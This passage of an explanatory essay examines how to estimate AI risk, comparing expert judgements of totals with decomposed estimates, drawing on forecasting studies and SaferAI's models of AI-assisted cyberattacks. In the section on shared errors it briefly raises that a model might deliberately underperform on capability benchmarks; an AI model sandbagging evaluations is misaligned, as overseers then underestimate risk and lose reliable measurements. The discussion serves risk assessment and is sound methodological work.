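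Finally, squared error penalizes underestimates and overestimates equally, which makes sense for inflation but much less for safety. If the rates in the 20-domain example are reversed, so that everyday advice fails 3% of the time and the other domains 1%, the overall rate is still 2%. With 50 prompts per domain, the unweighted pool has an RMSE of 0.96 points, against 1.22 for the weighted estimate, so the pool is better by that measure. But the pool gives 1.1% on average and is too low about 99 times out of 100. The weighted estimate becomes the better choice if the developer counts squared errors on the low side about three times as heavily as those on the high side.

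*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a method for scoring estimates of rare probabilities, with an adjustable setting for this asymmetry. A simpler rule applies when the harm from an error grows in proportion to its size. If an underestimate is 19 times as bad as an overestimate of the same size, the best figure to report is the 95th percentile of the plausible values, because 19/(19 + 1) is 95%. The developer should work out that percentile for the total, since adding up the domains' 95th percentiles would apply the same caution once for each of the 20 domains.

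## Asking experts for the total or for the parts

No record of AI-assisted attacks on power grids is long enough to fit a model to, so an assessor who wants a number for that risk has to ask experts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) rely on expert judgement for this reason in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and point out that the nuclear industry does the same. The assessor still has to choose whether to ask the experts for the total or to ask them for the parts and calculate the total from those.

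### How errors of judgement differ from sampling error

Where past data exist, judgement is a poor substitute for them. *The Sum and Its Parts*, by Kremer, Siemsen and Thomas, used three years of monthly demand data for 34 series from a large company. Statistical models fitted to the first two years predicted the third with an average error 23% lower than that of the company's own forecasts, which its staff had adjusted by hand.

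Asking more experts reduces the error of their average forecast much less than collecting more data reduces sampling error, because experts read the same reports and overlook the same things. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, the average of nine forecasts has about 75% of a single expert's typical error, and the average of a hundred still has about 71%.

A survey about computer worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves, shows how forecasters can share an error. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the most powerful kind of attack code within three months. The median cybersecurity expert said 2031, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, said 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both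 dates look too late, given what Anthropic's Claude Mythos could do in 2026.

Sampling error can also be calculated with a formula, whereas experts can only say how sure they feel. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, checked how well nine cybersecurity experts judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and the distance of their estimates from the group's average ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts adjusted their ranges sensibly and others hardly at all.

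### Forecasting two products by eye

Kremer, Siemsen and Thomas also ran laboratory experiments comparing direct forecasts of a total with sums of forecasts of its parts, which *Management Science* published in 2016. The figures here are from the working paper. Students saw 80 periods of past demand and forecast the next 30, one at a time. Some saw only the total for two products and forecast that. Others forecast both products, and the researchers added up their answers. Students in a third group each forecast one product, and the researchers paired them at random to get a total. Nearly 600 students took part in the first of the two studies.

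Each product's demand changed through lasting shocks, which moved its level for good, and passing shocks, which vanished after one period. The researchers varied how these shocks were correlated between the products. They made the two products alike, so that a perfect direct forecast and a perfect joint forecast of the parts would be identical. Any gap between the groups therefore came from human judgement. The table shows the average size of the miss for the total, ignoring its sign:

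| Shocks to the two products | Best possible | Direct | Parts, same person | Parts, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70.9 | 88.7 | 84.0 | 82.9 |
| Lasting and passing shocks both shared | 97.9 | 124.4 | 120.4 | 111.7 |
| Lasting and passing shocks both opposite | 17.6 | 19.2 | 45.4 | 59.1 |
| Lasting shocks shared, passing shocks opposite | 60.2 | 70.6 | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| Lasting shocks opposite, passing shocks shared | 70.9 | 86.3 | 92.4 | 95.9 |

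Most of the pattern arises because people's forecasts scatter at random, and scatter more when the series looks more erratic. When the products' shocks are opposite, the total is almost flat and easy to forecast, while each product's series is still erratic. When the shocks are shared, the total is the more erratic series, and adding up two people's forecasts lets some of their scatter cancel. Less of it cancelled when one person forecast both products, because that person tended to err in the same direction on both.

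Kremer and colleagues call the other habit "tunnel vision". Students who forecast the parts could see both series, but a surprise in one product had no detectable effect on their forecast for the other. In the fourth row, a jump in both products at once is almost certainly lasting, and the forecast for the total should move by 98% of the surprise. In the last row, such a jump is probably temporary, and the forecast should move by only 15%. Students who forecast the parts moved their forecasts by about 70% in every condition. Students who forecast the total moved theirs by 82% in the fourth row and 42% in the last, which is closer but still wrong.

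Kremer and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the last two conditions with 23 professional forecasters from a large American company, who had a statistical forecast as a guide. The professionals' errors were 12% and 11% lower when they forecast the total directly.

The correlations of 0.95 are extreme, and most pairs of the company's 34 real series were much less correlated. With independent products, adding up forecasts of the parts did 5% to 7% better than forecasting the total directly, which the theory had not predicted. Still, the experiments suggest that an assessor shouldn't expect people to work out on their own how the parts are correlated.

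### Splitting a quantity into factors

The studies that favour splitting mostly concern quantities calculated by multiplying factors together. J. Scott Armstrong, William Denniston and Matt Gordon (1975) divided 151 people at random into two groups. One group answered questions directly, such as how much Polaroid film Americans had used in a year. The other group estimated the pieces, such as the number of families and the share that owned the right camera, and the researchers multiplied them. Splitting produced better answers, especially where people knew little about the subject.

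Donald MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) then looked for the limits of this result by reanalysing two earlier studies. Splitting had improved accuracy in nine problems about very large and uncertain quantities, but not in six others. Their new experiments, with 280 people and ten problems, showed the same pattern, and splitting often made answers worse for the more ordinary quantities. In a review for forecasters, MacGregor (2001) advised splitting a question only when people can estimate the pieces more accurately than the whole, and warned that multiplying the pieces makes the answer especially sensitive to errors in the same direction.

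The yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks is a large and uncertain quantity, so this evidence favours splitting it into parts. But the questions in these experiments had familiar parts and answers that someone could look up. The chance that a criminal group with a particular AI model can move from one computer to the next inside a hospital is unfamiliar and can't be looked up. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence for and against splitting, and add that a model with more parts gives its builder more choices that outsiders will find hard to check.

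### Why judged parts can exceed the judged whole

The wording of a question changes the answer even when the event stays the same. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average probability of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages of 22%, 18% and 33% sum to 73%.

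Tversky and Koehler explain such results with *support theory*. On this theory, people judge a description of an event and not the event itself. Each description has some support s, which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind, and the judged probability of A as against B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the possibilities a description covers tends to raise its support, because it reminds people of ones they had overlooked. Suppose a fault has four equally likely causes, each with a support of 1 when named. A person judging one cause lumps the other three together as "something else", which may have a support of only 2. The judged probability of each cause is then 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, and the four sum to 133%. With only two possible causes, the two judgements would sum to 100%.

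An assessor who asks about many AI risks one by one may therefore collect figures that are too high when taken together. The Delphi averages for 24 AI risks could be partly inflated in this way, but nobody can check because the experts did not give an overall figure.

Asking only for the total has the opposite weakness. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start and gave them a list of causes that ended with "all other problems". People who saw the full list gave that last item 7.8%. When the researchers removed three causes that had together received 39%, the last item should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. An expert who gives one figure for all harm from AI may likewise give too little weight to harms nobody has mentioned.

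When an assessor splits one event into successive steps, the combined estimate can be too low. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, each 99% likely to succeed, and cautious experts never say more than 90%. The attack's true chance of success is about 90%, but multiplying the experts' answers gives at most about 35%. Murray and colleagues' cyber report partly avoids this problem because it leaves out steps that could hardly fail and keeps the existing figure for steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

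### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The nonprofit SaferAI has produced the most detailed attempt to build an AI risk figure from judged parts. Its cyber report covers nine scenarios, each of which pairs a type of attacker with a target and a method. They range from hobbyists sending fraudulent emails, through ransomware attacks on small and large companies, to sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by the most capable states. Each scenario has the same form:

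yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product. The team lists the steps an attack needs, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and multiplies their probabilities. In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year. The attack has five steps with success rates of 90%, 60%, 50%, 70% and 80%, which multiply to about 15%. The groups succeed about 151 times a year, and at $200,000 each the damage is about $30 million. If AI raised each of the four main factors by half, the damage would be about five times as high, at $153 million a year.

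The team first used incident data and case studies to estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, and then asked how AI would change it. It tied the answers to two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The experts imagined an AI model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty and said what an attacker could achieve with it. They did this for five levels of difficulty, so the team can estimate the risk from any new model using its benchmark scores.

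Asking experts for the parts is slow. The scenario for ransomware attacks on small companies has ten factors, so each expert had to supply 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, then revise them after a discussion. The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part. According to SaferAI's forum post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, this one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts, and one human expert reviewed the results. In the ransomware scenario, which has both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if a simulated expert's figures for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the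 damage per success are each half the human ones, the total is an eighth as large. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large.

The models' risk estimates were higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The team presents the numbers as a starting point for criticism and advises against basing decisions on them.

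### From the parts to a total, and the assumption of independence

The team can multiply the probabilities of the steps even if the steps aren't independent, because it asks for the chance of each step given success at the one before. A failure at any step ends the attack, so success at one step means the attacker has passed all the earlier ones. The product of these probabilities is exactly the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

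Each answer must be conditional on success at the earlier steps, though, as in the calculation of misalignment risk. Attackers who pass one step tend to be skilled enough to pass the next, so the product is too low if an expert gives each step's success rate among all attackers. Participants in Kremer and colleagues' experiments ignored this kind of link, so experts may too.

The team assumes that the main factors are independent once the benchmark scores are fixed. Suppose AI turns out to be either weak or strong in attackers' hands, with equal probability. If it is weak, there are 500 attempts a year with a 5% success rate. If it is strong, there are 1,500 with a 15% success rate. The expected number of successes is (25 + 225)/2 = 125. Multiplying the average number of attempts (1,000) by the average success rate (10%), as independence would allow, gives 100, which is 20% too low. The methods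 paper acknowledges that more attackers would probably try if attacks succeeded more often, and that the models don't include this link.

The team left it out for a practical reason. Statisticians can link separate distributions with functions called copulas, but the experts would then also have to estimate the strength of every link. The team doubts that badly estimated links would improve the result.

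To combine the experts' answers, a computer draws one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values, repeating this many thousands of times. This preserves an important kind of dependence, because an expert who thinks AI helps attackers a great deal will tend to give high answers throughout. Mixing one expert's estimate of the number of attackers with another's estimate of their success rates would cancel some of the disagreement between experts and make the total look more certain than it is.

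Each of the nine models gives a result in dollars a year, and expected damages can be added whether or not the scenarios are related. But Murray and colleagues say in the methods paper that they still lack a figure for total risk. They had to describe each scenario in detail so that experts could judge it, and nine detailed scenarios cover only part of the possible attacks, since their classification of attackers, targets and methods allows 560 combinations. An assessor would also have to add the means, but the forum post reports medians, and the medians of several skewed risks usually sum to less than the median of their total.

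The same error could affect all nine models. If the benchmark tests understate what an AI model can do, because the testers didn't draw out its full ability or it deliberately underperformed, every factor that depends on those tests is too low. The methods paper says this possibility will probably outweigh the uncertainty in any other factor.

### How errors in a product compound

An error in a small part of a sum has little effect on the total, but a factor that is 50% too high makes the whole product 50% too high. If each of six factors is 1.5 times its true value, the product is 1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4 times its true value.

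If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, as they do in a sum. The calculation is easiest in logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. An error by a factor of 1.5 is an error of ln 1.5 = 0.405 in the logarithm. If that is the standard deviation for each factor, six independent errors have a combined standard deviation of 0.405 × √6 = 0.993, and e^0.993 = 2.7. With a correlation r between any two errors, the √6 becomes √(6(1 + 5r)). The table shows the typical error of the product when each factor is typically off by 1.5 times:

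| Number of factors | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 | All in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 11.8 | 57.7 |

The table quantifies MacGregor's advice. If experts who estimate the total directly are typically off by a factor of 5, splitting the total into six factors is better only when the correlation between the factors' errors is below about 0.3. With ten factors, the limit falls to about 0.06. Experts who are generally too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI make related errors across the factors, which makes splitting less likely to help.

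Compounding also pulls the average above the median. In the human experts' results for ransomware, the average damage was above the upper quartile, the level that three quarters of the simulated outcomes stay below. If the damage were lognormally distributed, so that its logarithm followed a bell curve, the typical error would be at least a factor of 3.9 and the average at least 2.5 times the median. A company that compared the median with a limit on expected damage would then understate the expected damage by more than half.

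### The bottom line or the pieces

In 2026, a commenter named Fabien argued under SaferAI's forum post that asking cybersecurity experts directly for the yearly damage would give better estimates than SaferAI's approach, especially if the experts could see everything known about an AI model instead of two benchmark scores.

The main objection was that the formula leaves out some effects. If attacks become very profitable, more criminals will attempt them. If companies lose too much money, they will improve their defences, and governments may step in. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software. Suppose AI triples the number of successful attacks in the model. If defenders then halve the success rate, damage rises by a factor of only 1.5. If instead the profits double the number of attempts, damage rises by a factor of 6. An expert who estimates the total directly can allow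 for such reactions without writing them down.

The authors replied that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to answer. They cited a textbook on expert judgement that refers to several studies in favour of splitting, but conceded that these studies are old and may not apply to AI. They also said that experts often interpret even a narrow question differently, so people who answered a broad one might be picturing quite different events. The model is also meant to show where the risk comes from, so that defenders know which step to block and testers know what to measure.

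Another argument made for narrow questions was that experts agree on them more easily. Fabien thought this was a bad reason. If experts agree on every piece but disagree on the total, they must disagree about how the pieces fit together, and a formula chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. This criticism seems right. Nine experts could give identical answers to all 50 questions and still disagree widely about how defenders would react, and the model's margin of error would not include any of that disagreement.

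This argument resembles the one Grunfeld and Griliches had with their critics over equations for totals. Fabien's point is strongest where the model omits something large, as it does by keeping defences fixed while AI improves. But a direct answer includes the omitted effects only if the expert thinks of them, and the list of car faults suggests that people give too little weight to what nobody mentions. An assessor could reduce both problems by showing the experts a list of possible reactions before asking for the total. The claim that the parts reveal the sources of risk holds even if the total is wrong, although a badly chosen formula could lead defenders to focus on the wrong step.

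Halstead and Righetti came closest to comparing the two methods, because they asked experts for both the parts and the total. Their model multiplies each type of attacker's ability to launch a destructive worm by its willingness, combines the types into the chance of at least one attack, and multiplies that chance by the damage. If AI gave many more hackers the ability to write the necessary code, the model implied an extra $1 billion to $10 billion in damage a year. When asked directly, the experts expected total yearly damage to rise two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

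The gap between these answers doesn't show which method is better. The model covers only the first major attack, because the reaction to it would change everything that followed, while the direct question covered all attacks. Halstead and Righetti also supplied the model's damage figures. The first round had 21 respondents, and only four of the experts answered the second. The groups broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed sharply about its parts, such as how willing states would be to release a worm. Splitting the question exposed a disagreement that the totals had hidden, which supports one of SaferAI's arguments.

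SaferAI has not yet compared the two approaches, because experts' time is scarce and expensive. It plans to ask experts for both and use the direct answers to calibrate the detailed models. A large gap between the two would mean that something is missing or misjudged, but SaferAI would need outcomes to tell which answer is closer to the truth. The methods paper proposes registering predictions in advance for experiments that measure how much AI helps people with hacking tasks, and checking the models against security companies' attack counts. One model predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise enough that those companies should see it.

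Until such checks exist, an assessor who has both answers can average them, as a forecaster can average a direct and a bottom-up forecast. The geometric mean is the natural choice because the errors are multiplicative. For example, the geometric mean of $2 billion and $8 billion is $4 billion. If each answer is typically off by a factor of 5 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, their geometric mean is typically off by a factor of 4.
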